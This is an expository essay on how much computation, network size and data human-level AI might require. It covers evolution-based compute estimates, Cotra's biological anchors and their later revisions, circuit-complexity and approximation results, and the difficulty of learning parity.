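Evolution produced general intelligence without foresight, and Shulman and Bostrom distinguished two ways of arguing from this that engineers could produce it too. The first is that the problem can't be very hard if a process without foresight solved it, so engineers should be able to solve it as well. This assumes that engineers are good at finding what evolution found, which needs separate evidence. The second is that engineers could run an evolutionary process on a fast enough computer. This needs no clever ideas, but it does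 need an estimate of how fast the computer must be.

"How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?" estimates the computing power needed to simulate the evolution of nervous systems. If all 10¹⁹ insects had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, they would have 10²⁴ in total, which the paper raises to 10²⁵ to allow for other animals. Simulating one neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP per second with a very simple model and 1.2 million with a realistic electrical model, and more detailed models can take 10,000 times more than that. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer would have to run the simulation a billion times faster than real time.

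They put the result between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second. The upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one seems to come out at 10³⁴ with the least demanding neuron model they mentioned, which needs about one FLOP per second. The fastest computer of the time reached 10¹⁶. At their assumed rate of a tenfold improvement every 6.7 years, computers would reach only about 10³¹ after a century.

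An engineer could avoid much of evolution's waste. A great deal of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as immune systems. Mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring, and selection often worked against larger brains because they use more energy. Shulman and Bostrom thought that selecting directly for intelligence could reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude, but they couldn't tell whether the reduction was 5, 10 or 25 orders.

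### Whether Earth was lucky

The estimate also assumes that a second run of evolution would produce intelligence. Intelligence may evolve on most planets with life, or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Our existence doesn't show which, because in either case everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it did evolve. If it evolves on one planet in a million, engineers should expect to need about a million runs, and so about a million times as much computation.

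Philosophers disagree about what we can infer here from our existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrated the disagreement with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. One of them learns that her room number is ten or lower. Under the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were randomly chosen from everyone who exists. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% are after tails, so she should give heads a probability of 100/101. If she also accepts the self-indication assumption, she should treat her existence as evidence for possibilities with more people. This makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before she looks at her room number, and the two effects cancel out.

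Under the self-indication assumption, intelligence is 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely to be easy to evolve as hard, because easy evolution would produce so many more observers like us. The same assumption also makes it certain that the world contains infinitely many observers like us, if we start by giving that any probability above zero. Many people would reject a rule that leads to such strong conclusions from so little evidence. If we use only the self-sampling assumption and compare ourselves with other intelligent beings, the fact that we evolved is not evidence about how hard it was.

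Crows, elephants and octopuses evolved complex learning and tool use separately from our ancestors, and our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Observers could exist without these animals, so this evidence avoids the selection effect. It suggests that evolving a fairly clever animal from one with a simple nervous system isn't very hard. It doesn't show how hard it was for nervous systems to evolve in the first place, and octopus brains may work in a way that would never scale up to human-level intelligence.

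The timing of evolution also gives evidence about how many hard steps it required, where a hard step is one that would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n hard steps in a row within time t is proportional to tⁿ, so when n is large, the planets that succeed usually do so near the end of the time available. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may have 1.1 billion habitable years left, so we appeared about 80% of the way through. Among planets that succeed, the share that do so this early is about 0.8ⁿ, which is 21% for seven steps and about 1% for twenty.

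Evolution therefore probably didn't need hundreds of lucky steps, but a few of the steps could still have been extremely unlikely. Robin Hanson illustrated this with a burglar who has an hour to pick five locks. If we hear only about burglars who succeed, a lock that would normally take a million years to pick seems to take about as long as one that would normally take an hour. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that selection effects weaken the argument from evolution but don't refute it.

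### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at the funder Open Philanthropy, used estimates like these to forecast when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used six "biological anchors" to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods.

The lowest anchor is the computation a brain does while growing up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 32 years (about 10⁹ seconds) comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's summary of her report gives a higher figure for this anchor, about 10²⁷, which she raised to a median of 10²⁸, partly because engineered products are usually less efficient than natural ones.

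The highest anchor is the computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed an average of 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each with about as much computing power as a nematode worm, and arrived at a median estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP. Over a billion years, this is about 3,000 FLOP per second for each animal.

Three of the other anchors assume a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain. They differ in the horizon, roughly the length of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the network better. The genome anchor assumes a network with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

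We can convert these numbers into energy. An efficient AI chip does roughly 10¹² operations per joule, and the world generates about 1.1 × 10²⁰ joules of electricity a year.

| Anchor | Median FLOP | Cotra's weight | World electricity needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 48 minutes |
| Short horizon (up to 17 minutes) | 10³² | 15% | 11 months |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 9 years |
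| Medium horizon (up to 12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 270 years |
| Long horizon (up to 32 years) | 10³⁷ | 20% | 90,000 years |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 900 million years |

*Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six are too low.*

Repeating evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP would take 10²⁹ joules, or nearly a billion years of the world's electricity. The largest known training run, estimated at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, takes 5 × 10¹⁴ joules, or about 140 gigawatt-hours before cooling and other overheads. The world generates that in under two and a half minutes. Running evolution again is infeasible by any ordinary standard, though not impossible, since the Sun gives off 10²⁹ joules in less than five minutes. But that rules out only one route to human-level AI, and another might need no more computation than a large training run.

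Cotra put more than half of her weight on anchors that would take centuries' worth of electricity or more on present chips, so her forecast depended on costs falling. She expected better algorithms to halve the computation required every two to three years, and the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years for some time. She also expected developers to spend up to 1% of the largest economy's output on one training run. These assumptions gave a median date of about 2050.

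*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Scott Alexander, 2026) traces how that date later changed. Cotra moved it to 2040 in 2022. The next year, Tom Davidson published a version that allowed for AI speeding up AI research, which gave 2043. When John Crox put more recent data into Davidson's model in 2025, he got 2030.

Most of the change came from the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed 30% a year, based mainly on a study of image classifiers, but Alexander reported that algorithms for the most advanced AI had improved about threefold a year. Combined with changes in spending and prices, this meant that effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year, rather than the 3.6-fold the forecasts had implied. It had to grow by about twelve orders of magnitude, which takes 22 years at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one.

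These revisions corrected estimates of how fast available computation grows, but they didn't test how much is enough. Nobody will know which anchor was closest until someone builds such a system. The anchors are also uncertain by large factors. Alexander gave 10⁴⁵ FLOP for the evolution anchor, ten thousand times the figure in Epoch AI's summary, though rerunning evolution is infeasible at either figure.

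### Do biological costs limit engineered ones?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, argued in 2021 that nobody should use biology to estimate how much computation AI needs. A brain uses 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy so differently. He thought they use computation just as differently. Moravec estimated in 1988 that a brain does about 10¹³ operations a second, and expected human-level AI around 2010, when supercomputers would be that fast. By 2011 the fastest supercomputer was a thousand times faster than his estimate for the brain, and human-level AI hadn't arrived.

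Yudkowsky also expected engineers to find methods that need much less computation than the ones Cotra considered. He was confident that a mind could run on fewer operations than a brain uses, because chips can do billions of precise sequential steps a second, while neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second.

Holden Karnofsky, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra's figures were meant as a soft upper limit. If someone finds a method that needs less computing power, AI arrives sooner and the limit still holds. This is a good answer to much of what Yudkowsky wrote, since an argument that AI will need less computing power than expected supports the view that it is feasible.

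It doesn't address his other point, that a limit on cost matters only if the method works. Yudkowsky suspected that a 2020-style language model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, the leading model of that year. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to such a model would probably succeed. Alexander judged in 2026 that progress had mostly continued along the measured trends without the change of approach Yudkowsky expected. That supports Karnofsky's view so far, but although the trends have held for six years, they may still end before models reach some human abilities.

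A firm upper limit on the resources needed for general AI is hard to set because the best-tested route, evolution, is also the most demanding. It has produced human intelligence at least once, but repeating it would take more resources than anyone has. Companies can afford to train large networks, but the claim that this will produce every human ability rests on extrapolation.

### A brain that exists and a brain that someone can find

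Another objection, which underlies both Gil Kalai's speculation and the Ingenia theorem, is that a brain proves that an efficient program exists but not that engineers could find it.

The human genome limits how much of that program evolution could have built into a child's brain. The genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or six billion bits. Describing the brain's synapses takes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 500,000 times as many. The rest has to come from growth and experience. But a short description can be hard to find, just as a secret encryption key is.

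Evolution's success is the better reply. Shulman and Bostrom cited a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived. If each tested a different string of bits, 10⁴⁰ creatures could try every string of about 133 bits. Evolution found a genome of six billion bits, so it can't have worked by trying every possible genome. Small changes to a working genome must often have produced another working genome, and sometimes a slightly better one. A secret key can't be found through such gradual improvements, because in a good cipher a nearly correct guess looks no better than any other.

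The reply is only as strong as the case that Earth wasn't extremely lucky. It also concerns evolution's search, whereas a network trained on text searches a different space for a different kind of program. Still, it is evidence that searching for human intelligence isn't like searching for a key. The Ingenia theorem doesn't address that difference because it covers every distribution that a fast program can generate.

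### The world that evolution got for nothing

The estimates for evolution count the computation done by neurons but leave out the animals' environment. Evolution had a physically realistic environment "for free", as Shulman and Bostrom put it, but a computer would have to simulate the predators, food and weather. If this took a thousand times as much computation as the brains, Cotra's estimate would rise from 10⁴¹ to about 10⁴⁴. Simulating every particle would take far too much computation to be feasible.

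Using the real world instead of a simulated environment wouldn't help much. Shulman and Bostrom considered giving the evolving programs robot bodies, but robots would have to act in real time, as animals do, so the important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

They answered that a copy of nature is unlikely to be the best place to evolve intelligence. Programs had already learned in very simple worlds, such as board games and theorem-proving systems, and engineers could design an environment that rewards abstract reasoning directly. This is plausible, but nobody knows how simple such a world can be and still produce general intelligence. Until someone does, 10⁴¹ isn't a true upper limit, even for a planet where evolution reliably succeeds.

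Language models avoid part of this work because people have already lived in the world and written about it. A model can therefore learn about the real world with few resources, as long as someone has recorded the relevant part.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, gave a different reason in 2019 for relying on computation. He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computation work best in the end, by a large margin. Researchers keep trying to build in what people know about a subject. This helps at first, but computation keeps getting cheaper, and methods that can use more of it eventually do better. He called this "the bitter lesson" because researchers had disliked learning it.

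Sutton's examples included chess, where deep search beat the world champion in 1997 while many researchers were trying to capture how people understand the game. About twenty years later, programs that combined search with learning from self-play succeeded at Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton named search and learning as the two kinds of method that seem able to use any amount of computation.

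The lesson describes a historical pattern and gives no estimate of what any future system will cost. It also can't apply to every general method. AIXItl's search through all programs is as general as a computable method could be, but doubling its computation only lets it consider programs one bit longer. The methods that succeeded improved quickly enough with added computation for its falling price to matter. They also kept some built-in knowledge. The 1997 chess machine evaluated positions using rules that experts had helped to write, and convolutional networks are designed on the assumption that nearby pixels are related.

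Goldfeder and colleagues accept Sutton's lesson and still argue for specialised systems. These positions are compatible because Sutton's lesson is about how to build a system, while their argument is about how many tasks it should handle. For example, DeepMind's AlphaZero used the same method of search and learning for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but trained a separate network to play each game.

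## How large a network must be

Most of Cotra's biological anchors assume that a network about as large as a brain is large enough for human-level AI. The universal approximation theorem doesn't establish this, because it sets no limit on how large the network may need to be, and later results support Cybenko's suspicion that most functions need astronomical numbers of units. People still dispute whether the functions that matter in practice resemble most functions in this respect.

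### Most functions have no small circuit

Claude Shannon studied a version of this question for electrical switches in *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949). *Circuit Size versus Uniform Complexity* (Beame, 2008) gives the modern form of his result, which is that nearly every yes-or-no function of n bits needs a circuit of at least about 2ⁿ/n AND, OR and NOT gates. For n = 100, that is 1.27 × 10²⁸ gates, or about 127 trillion for each synapse in a brain.

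The proof compares the number of small circuits with the number of functions. To describe a circuit, we list each gate's type and the sources of its two inputs. With 10²⁸ gates, this takes about 188 bits per gate. But we can number the gates in any order without changing the circuit, so each circuit has a vast number of equivalent descriptions. Counting each circuit only once brings the figure below 100 bits per gate, so circuits of this size can compute fewer than 2 to the power 10³⁰ functions. There are 2 to the power 1.27 × 10³⁰ functions on 100 bits, so the fraction that have a circuit with 10²⁸ gates is less than one in 2 to the power 2 × 10²⁹.

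No function needs many more gates than this. In *Circuit Complexity and the Polytime Hierarchy*, Beame and Sabharwal (2004) credit Oleg Lupanov with proving in 1965 that about 2ⁿ/n gates are enough for every function. A well-designed circuit therefore improves on a lookup table's 2ⁿ rows by a factor of only about n.

The same count applies to neural networks, and LeCun used it for brains. If each parameter takes 16 bits, a network with a fixed layout needs about 8 × 10²⁸ parameters to have enough settings to match every function of 100 bits. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) proves a related result that doesn't depend on the precision of the parameters. Suppose someone labels a set of points by tossing a coin for each one. If the number of points is far enough above the number of parameters times the square of the number of layers, then almost certainly no choice of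 weights gets more than three quarters of the labels right.

However, Shannon's argument doesn't identify any particular hard function, so it gives no reason to think that recognising faces or translating sentences is one. Umans's *Circuit Lower Bounds* gives 4.5n gates as the best lower bound then proved for a problem in NP. For 100 bits that is 450 gates, compared with 10²⁸ for a typical function. Most theorists believe that some problems in NP need exponentially many gates, but proving it would also prove that P and NP are different.

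### Numerical inputs and the curse of dimensionality

Many networks take numbers as inputs, such as the brightness of each pixel. A simple way to approximate a function of d numbers is to divide each number's range into short intervals, which splits the input space into cells, and use a small group of units for each cell. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) shows that this takes about (1/δ)ᵈ units, where δ is the width of a cell.

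Suppose the function's output never changes faster than its input. For an error of at most ε, the cells must then be about ε wide, and a network with d inputs needs on the order of ε⁻ᵈ units. At ε = 0.1, that is 10 units for one input, 100 for two and 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred. The last figure is ten billion times the number of bits that Lloyd estimates all the matter in the universe can register. Mathematicians call this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality.

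A cleverer construction can't avoid the problem for functions in general. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, consider functions of d variables whose derivatives up to order m are bounded, so a larger m means a smoother function. To approximate any such function to within an error of ε, a network with one hidden layer needs on the order of ε^(−d/m) units. They cite a proof that no reasonable method of approximation can do better if smoothness is all we know about the function.

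Adding layers doesn't help by itself either. *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (Tang, 2025) constructs deep networks for functions of this kind, and the number of parameters still grows as ε^(−d/m), apart from a logarithmic factor.

Some functions avoid the curse of dimensionality even with one hidden layer. A network can approximate the functions that Barron studied, which have limited high-frequency variation, to within an error of ε using a number of units proportional to 1/ε², regardless of the number of inputs. At ε = 0.1, 1/ε² is 100, but the constant of proportionality depends on the amount of variation and can be large. Mukherjee and Talukdar report that Y. Makovoz later improved the exponent and proved that his version was optimal, but for 100 inputs this only reduces the 100 to about 95.

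### Functions made of small steps

Poggio and colleagues found a much larger saving for functions that combine many small steps. In their main example, each step takes two inputs and the steps form a tree. With eight inputs, the function has the form

f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₇(h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈)))

A function that breaks down into small steps can take far less space to store than one that doesn't. Suppose a function has 100 inputs and each can take ten values. A single lookup table for it has 10¹⁰⁰ rows. But if the function is a tree of two-input steps, and each step's output also takes one of ten values, we can store a separate table for each step. There are 99 steps and each table has 100 rows, which makes 9,900 rows in total.

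A deep network can do the same with continuous numbers by giving each step its own group of units. Each step has only two inputs, so it needs about ε⁻² units, and the whole network needs about d × ε⁻². For d = 100 and ε = 0.1 this comes to about 10⁴ units, compared with 10¹⁰⁰ for an arbitrary function. Smoothness reduces both figures, but the tree has a large advantage throughout this range:

| Order of bounded derivatives, m | Arbitrary function of 100 inputs | Tree of two-input steps |
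| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 9,900 |
| 2 | 10⁵⁰ | 990 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 157 |

*Units needed for an error of 0.1, without constant factors.*

The constant factors matter because each step passes its errors on to the next. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) bounds the total error. A tree with 100 inputs has seven levels. If no step magnifies the errors it receives, the final error can be up to seven times the error of one step. Keeping it to 0.1 then takes about 4,900 units per step, or 485,000 in total. If every step can double the errors it receives, the final error can be up to 127 times the error of one step, and the network needs about 160 million units, which is far more than 10⁴ but still negligible beside 10¹⁰⁰.

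The comparison is also not direct, because the figure of 10¹⁰⁰ is for the hardest functions with a given smoothness, and a particular tree may be much easier. For example, the sum of 100 numbers is a tree of additions, but a network with one hidden layer can compute it with very few units. Poggio and colleagues acknowledged that they had no general proof that shallow networks fail on trees, though they listed particular functions for which this has been proved.

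An engineer doesn't have to know the exact tree. The saving remains if the network's connections include those of the function, although any unnecessary connections reduce it. Poggio and colleagues also tested whether this kind of structure helps with real images. They trained two five-layer networks in which each unit took input from a small patch of the layer below. One used the same weights at every position, as convolutional networks do, and the other had separate weights for each position. Both did much better on a standard set of small photographs than networks without the restriction to patches. This suggests that combining nearby inputs in stages suits images, but it is only indirect evidence about size, because the experiment measured what the networks learned rather than the smallest network that could do the task.

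### The parity of 30 bits

Parity is a simple function for which we can count the gates exactly. The parity of 30 bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a circuit must compute the parity of 30 bits as an OR of ANDs, where each AND detects a pattern in the input and the OR outputs 1 if any AND does. Every AND must take all 30 bits as input. If it left one out, flipping that bit would change the parity but not the AND's output. Each AND can therefore output 1 for only one input. Half of the 2³⁰ inputs have odd parity, so the circuit needs 2²⁹ ANDs, or 536,870,912.

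A circuit that combines the bits one at a time needs only 29 XOR gates, each of which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The first gate combines the first two bits, and each later gate combines the previous gate's output with the next bit. If only AND, OR and NOT gates are available, four of them can replace each XOR gate, making 116 in total. Each extra input bit adds one XOR gate to this circuit but doubles the number of AND gates in the other circuit.

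The exponential size comes from combining few layers with weak gates. Johan Håstad proved in the 1980s that AND, OR and NOT circuits with any fixed number of layers need more than polynomially many gates to compute parity. But a neural unit can add up all its inputs before it responds, which makes parity easy. *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Eldan and Shamir, 2015) describes a network with one hidden layer in which the first unit switches on if at least one bit is 1, the second if at least two are, and so on. The output adds the first unit, subtracts the second, adds the third, and keeps alternating. If three bits are 1, three units switch on and the output is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. If four are, the output is 0.

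A shallow network can compute the parity of 30 bits with 30 hidden units. Poggio and colleagues listed parity as a function that deep networks represent with exponentially fewer units than shallow ones. This construction shows that the claim is false for ordinary neural networks, even if a similar lower bound holds for another type of circuit.

### Functions that need depth

Some other functions do require far more units in a shallow neural network than in a deep one. Telgarsky used a function that folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half, rising from 0 to 1 over the first half and falling back to 0 over the second. Two ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, can compute it. Each time the fold is applied to its own output, the number of straight pieces in the graph doubles, so ten folds in a row produce a zigzag with 1,024 pieces from 20 units. In a network with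 one hidden layer, each ReLU adds at most one bend, so the same zigzag needs at least 1,023 units.

He turned this into a theorem about networks with several layers. For every whole number k, some network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units computes a function that no ReLU network with at most k layers and at most 2ᵏ units can approximate with an average error below 1/64. When k = 10, the deep network has 3,012 units and the shallower one must have more than 1,024, so the theorem guarantees no saving. When k = 20, the deep network has 24,012 units and the shallower one must have more than a million.

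*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a stronger version, in which the numbers of layers and units in the deep network grow only as k². But for k = 10, the function in that version goes up and down more than 10³⁰ times between 0 and 1. These oscillations are too close together to tell apart with the 64-bit numbers that computers commonly use. The function shows that depth can save units, but few practical tasks are likely to resemble it.

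Eldan and Shamir found a less extreme function, which depends almost entirely on the input's distance from the centre of the space. A network with two hidden layers can square each coordinate and add the squares in its first hidden layer, then apply a function of the sum in its second. With one hidden layer, the number of units has to grow exponentially with the number of inputs, d. The theorem doesn't give the constants, so we can't use it to calculate a minimum size for 100 inputs. Even with two hidden layers, the size guaranteed to be enough grows as d^(19/4), which is about three billion at d = 100 before multiplying by a constant.

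This function also becomes steeper as the number of inputs grows. In *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (2019), Itay Safran, Eldan and Shamir studied functions of distance that don't become steeper. They proved that, for any fixed error ε, a network with one hidden layer can approximate these functions with a number of units polynomial in the number of inputs. But the exponent in their bound is proportional to ε⁻⁹, which is a billion at ε = 0.1, so the bound is too large to show whether a shallow network of practical size exists.

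### A compact network for every efficient program

In *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity*, Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), including Tomaso Poggio, make the much broader claim that every function a computer can calculate in polynomial time can be represented by a deep network of polynomial size. They argue that this is because all such functions are compositionally sparse, meaning that each is a combination of polynomially many steps that each depend on at most a small, fixed number of inputs.

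The proof converts a program into a circuit:

1. Take a Turing machine that computes the function in T steps, and write out the contents of its tape after each step as a row.
2. Each cell in a row depends only on a few neighbouring cells in the row above, so a small, fixed group of gates can calculate it. Up to T rows of about T cells give a circuit with on the order of T² gates.
3. Replace any gate that has many inputs with a tree of two-input gates. For example, eleven two-input ANDs can replace a twelve-input AND.
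4. Treat each gate as one step of the function.

A more careful construction reduces the number of gates from T² to T × log T. Beame explains that the construction first rearranges the computation so that the machine's tape position at each step doesn't depend on the input. The circuit then needs gates only around that position. For a million steps, this lowers the count from about 10¹² to 20 million, before constant factors.

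Danhofer and colleagues then apply the d × ε⁻² result to get a neural network. This needs more care than they give it, because errors can grow over the many steps of a long program. If each of 100 successive steps could double the error from the step before, keeping the final error to 0.1 would take about 10⁶² units per step. Poggio's later paper, which lists the language model GPT-5 as a co-author, avoids the problem by fixing the precision and replacing each gate with a small group of neural units. For example, a single ReLU computes AND as max(0, x + y − 1). This is exact when the inputs are 0 or 1, so errors don't accumulate. The units can also correct slightly inaccurate signals.

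The result is sound, but part of it is true by definition. Every yes-or-no function can be built from two-input gates, including the ones in Shannon's count that need 10²⁸ of them. A compositionally sparse function is one that needs only polynomially many. For functions of bits, "compositionally sparse" therefore means little more than "has a small circuit", and the theorem mostly restates the known fact that fast programs have small circuits. It doesn't show that every task has a tidy hierarchy like the one convolutional networks use in images.

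The more steps the program takes, the larger the network must be. If the program takes n¹⁰ steps, the circuit for 100-bit inputs has at least 10²⁰ gates. Each network handles inputs of only one length and precision, so a longer input needs a new network, though a short program can generate them all. The construction may also need about as many layers as the program takes steps. A transformer, which has a fixed number of layers, would need a chain of thought to run such a program.

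### Whether size is the obstacle

Despite these limits, the theorem answers a general objection to neural networks based on size. If people can do a task, their brains compute it, and we can estimate the size of a circuit that would do the same. Suppose Carlsmith is right that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to match a brain, and allow 10,000 gates for each operation. A circuit for what a brain computes in one second would then need about 10¹⁹ gates. That is a large number, but ten chips could do that much work in a second. A typical function of the million bits in LeCun's optic nerve would need far more gates, a number 301,024 digits long.

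So someone who thinks that networks must become impossibly large has to show that the task takes too much computation. That may be true of some tasks, such as finding the best move on chessboards of any size. But brains and conventional software would also fail at a task with no efficient program, so such a task would give no special reason to doubt neural networks. LeCun's complaint that a two-layer image network would be impractically big is compatible with this, because deep networks can use structure that a two-layer one can't. Van Rooij and colleagues don't argue that networks would have to be too large, since they grant that a short, fast program for human behaviour may exist.

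A small network may exist without anyone being able to obtain it. Beame and Sabharwal note that some problems no computer can solve have small circuits. One example is a function that outputs 1 for every input of length n if the nth computer program eventually stops, and 0 if it doesn't. For each n, either a circuit that always outputs 0 or one that always outputs 1 is correct. But no procedure can determine which one is correct for every n, because that would solve the halting problem.

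Functions with efficient programs don't have this problem, since anyone who knows the program can convert it into a compact network. A learner has only examples, which may be of little help in finding that network. A cryptographic hash has a compact network, yet Danhofer and colleagues accept that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can learn from examples alone every function that has a small circuit.

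## How much data and search learning needs

A learner that has to find a small network needs enough examples and enough computation, and having plenty of one does not make up for lacking the other.

### Examples for a smooth function

Suppose a learner knows only that a function of d numbers is smooth, and that each example gives the function's value with some random error. With n examples, the squared error of the best possible method, on the hardest functions of this kind, falls in proportion to

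n^(−2s/(2s+d))

where s measures smoothness, roughly as the number of bounded derivatives. Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, give this as the classical benchmark.

For s = 1, dividing the input space into cells again shows where the formula comes from. There are 10ᵈ cells of width 0.1, and estimating one value for each leaves a squared error of about 0.01. If the random errors in the examples have a variance of 1, reducing the variance of their average to 0.01 takes about 100 examples per cell. The total is 10^(2+d) examples, which matches the formula for a squared error of 0.01, ignoring constant factors.

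| Number of inputs, d | Examples needed |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 10⁴ |
| 10 | 10¹² |
| 26 | 10²⁸ |
| 43 | 10⁴⁵ |
| 150,528 | 10^150,530 |

The last row is for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for networks trained on ImageNet. About 1.3 million labelled photographs are enough for a network to name the main object in most new photographs, so the network must be using something besides smoothness in the pixels.

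### What real images have besides smoothness

Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated how many numbers are needed to describe a position within that part. In a space of d dimensions, doubling the distance from a point multiplies the number of neighbours within that distance by 2ᵈ, so they estimated d from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. For ImageNet they got between 26 and 43, depending on how many neighbours they counted.

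Pope and colleagues also tested whether intrinsic dimension affects learning. They used a network to generate pictures of two breeds of dog, which let them control how many dimensions the pictures varied along. Classifiers needed more examples when that number rose from 16 to 128. Enlarging the pictures, which adds pixels but no new variation, made little difference. The pattern was less regular on real photographs, and they concluded that intrinsic dimension is not the only property that affects how many examples a learner needs.

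The table supports that conclusion. Reducing the dimensions from 150,528 to 26 removes nearly all of the exponent in the number of examples needed, but that number is still 10²⁸, about 10²² times as many as ImageNet contains. A 26-dimensional cube has about 67 million corners, so a million images couldn't put even one at each corner.

Greater smoothness could reduce the number of examples needed. By the same formula, a million are enough if s is 6.5 for 26 dimensions, or about 11 for 43. But nobody has shown that the labels of photographs vary that smoothly, and the formula omits constant factors that may be very large.

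Another possibility is that the function is built from small steps. Huang and colleagues report earlier results in which the number of inputs to each step replaces d in the formula, apart from logarithmic factors. With two inputs per step and s = 1, the formula gives about 10⁴ examples before constant factors, however many pixels the image has. Those results apply to networks with fewer parameters than examples, but most large networks have far more. Huang and colleagues proved a much weaker bound that covers larger networks if their weights are small enough overall. For a tree of two-input steps with 128 inputs and s = 1, it guarantees a squared error of 0.01 only after about 10⁸⁸ examples. They say the bound may not be the best possible, so networks may need fewer examples than that. The theory explains how a million images could be enough, but it doesn't predict that figure.

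These results also assume that the learner finds the network with the lowest error on its examples, and they exclude the computation needed to find it.

### A parity hidden among 1,000 bits

A small network can compute the parity of any set of bits, but a learner may first have to discover which bits are in the set. Suppose each input has 1,000 random bits and the label is the parity of ten of them. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of ten.

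Identifying the right set takes few examples. A wrong set predicts the label correctly for exactly half of all inputs, so each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets. An average of 0.2 wrong sets remain after 80 examples, and the chance that any remain after 100 is below one in a million.

Testing the sets one at a time takes much longer, about eight million years for a machine that tests a billion a second. The search takes a lot of computation but is feasible, because 2.6 × 10²³ is a small fraction of the 5 × 10²⁶ operations in the largest known training run. With 20 relevant bits instead of ten, about 140 examples would identify the set, but there would be 3.4 × 10⁴¹ sets, too many to test.

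More data can make this search easy. Each example is an equation about which bits are in the set, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. With slightly more than 1,000 examples, the learner can solve the equations by Gaussian elimination, the method students learn for simultaneous equations. This takes about 1,000³ steps, or one second on the same machine, and works for any number of relevant bits. Parity without errors is therefore easy for some learners, although people often cite it as hard for all of them.

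Errors in the labels make the problem hard again. If 10% of the labels are wrong, about 150 examples still carry enough information to identify ten relevant bits. But elimination usually gives a useless answer if even one equation is wrong, and the chance that 1,000 labels are all correct is less than one in 10⁴⁵. Barak, Edelman and colleagues note in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) that theorists believe the number of steps must then grow as n to a power proportional to k, where n is the number of bits and k the number of relevant ones. Nobody has proved this, though several encryption schemes depend on it.

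### Parity and gradient descent

Engineers train neural networks by gradient descent. They calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the average error on a batch of examples, then adjust all the weights slightly to reduce that error. This works well when a partly correct answer has a lower error than a wrong one. But in parity, a set containing only nine of the ten relevant bits predicts the label no better than a coin toss. Similarly, a nearly correct guess at a secret key does no better than a wrong one.

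The average gradient contains some information about the hidden set, but very little. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, use an earlier theorem to limit how much the gradient, averaged over all inputs, varies from one possible hidden set to another. The variance is at most the squared size of the model's gradient divided by the number of possible sets. For ten bits out of 1,000, the typical difference is therefore at most about two parts in a trillion. For 500 out of 1,000, the limit is about one part in 10¹⁵⁰, and rounding errors would hide a difference that small.

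Gaussian elimination avoids this problem because it compares examples with one another, whereas gradient descent normally processes each example separately and adds up the results. Kim and Suzuki mention a 2020 proof by Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon that a neural network trained by gradient descent can learn parity in polynomial time. But the proof uses a network designed to carry out another algorithm during its training, so we can conclude little from it about the networks people normally use.

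Barak and colleagues tested ordinary networks on small cases with n = 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which k = 2, 3 or 4 were relevant. They tried 15 network designs with many training settings. In every combination, at least one learning rate led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials. The number of steps grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k, which is close to the theoretical minimum for learners that rely on noisy averages.

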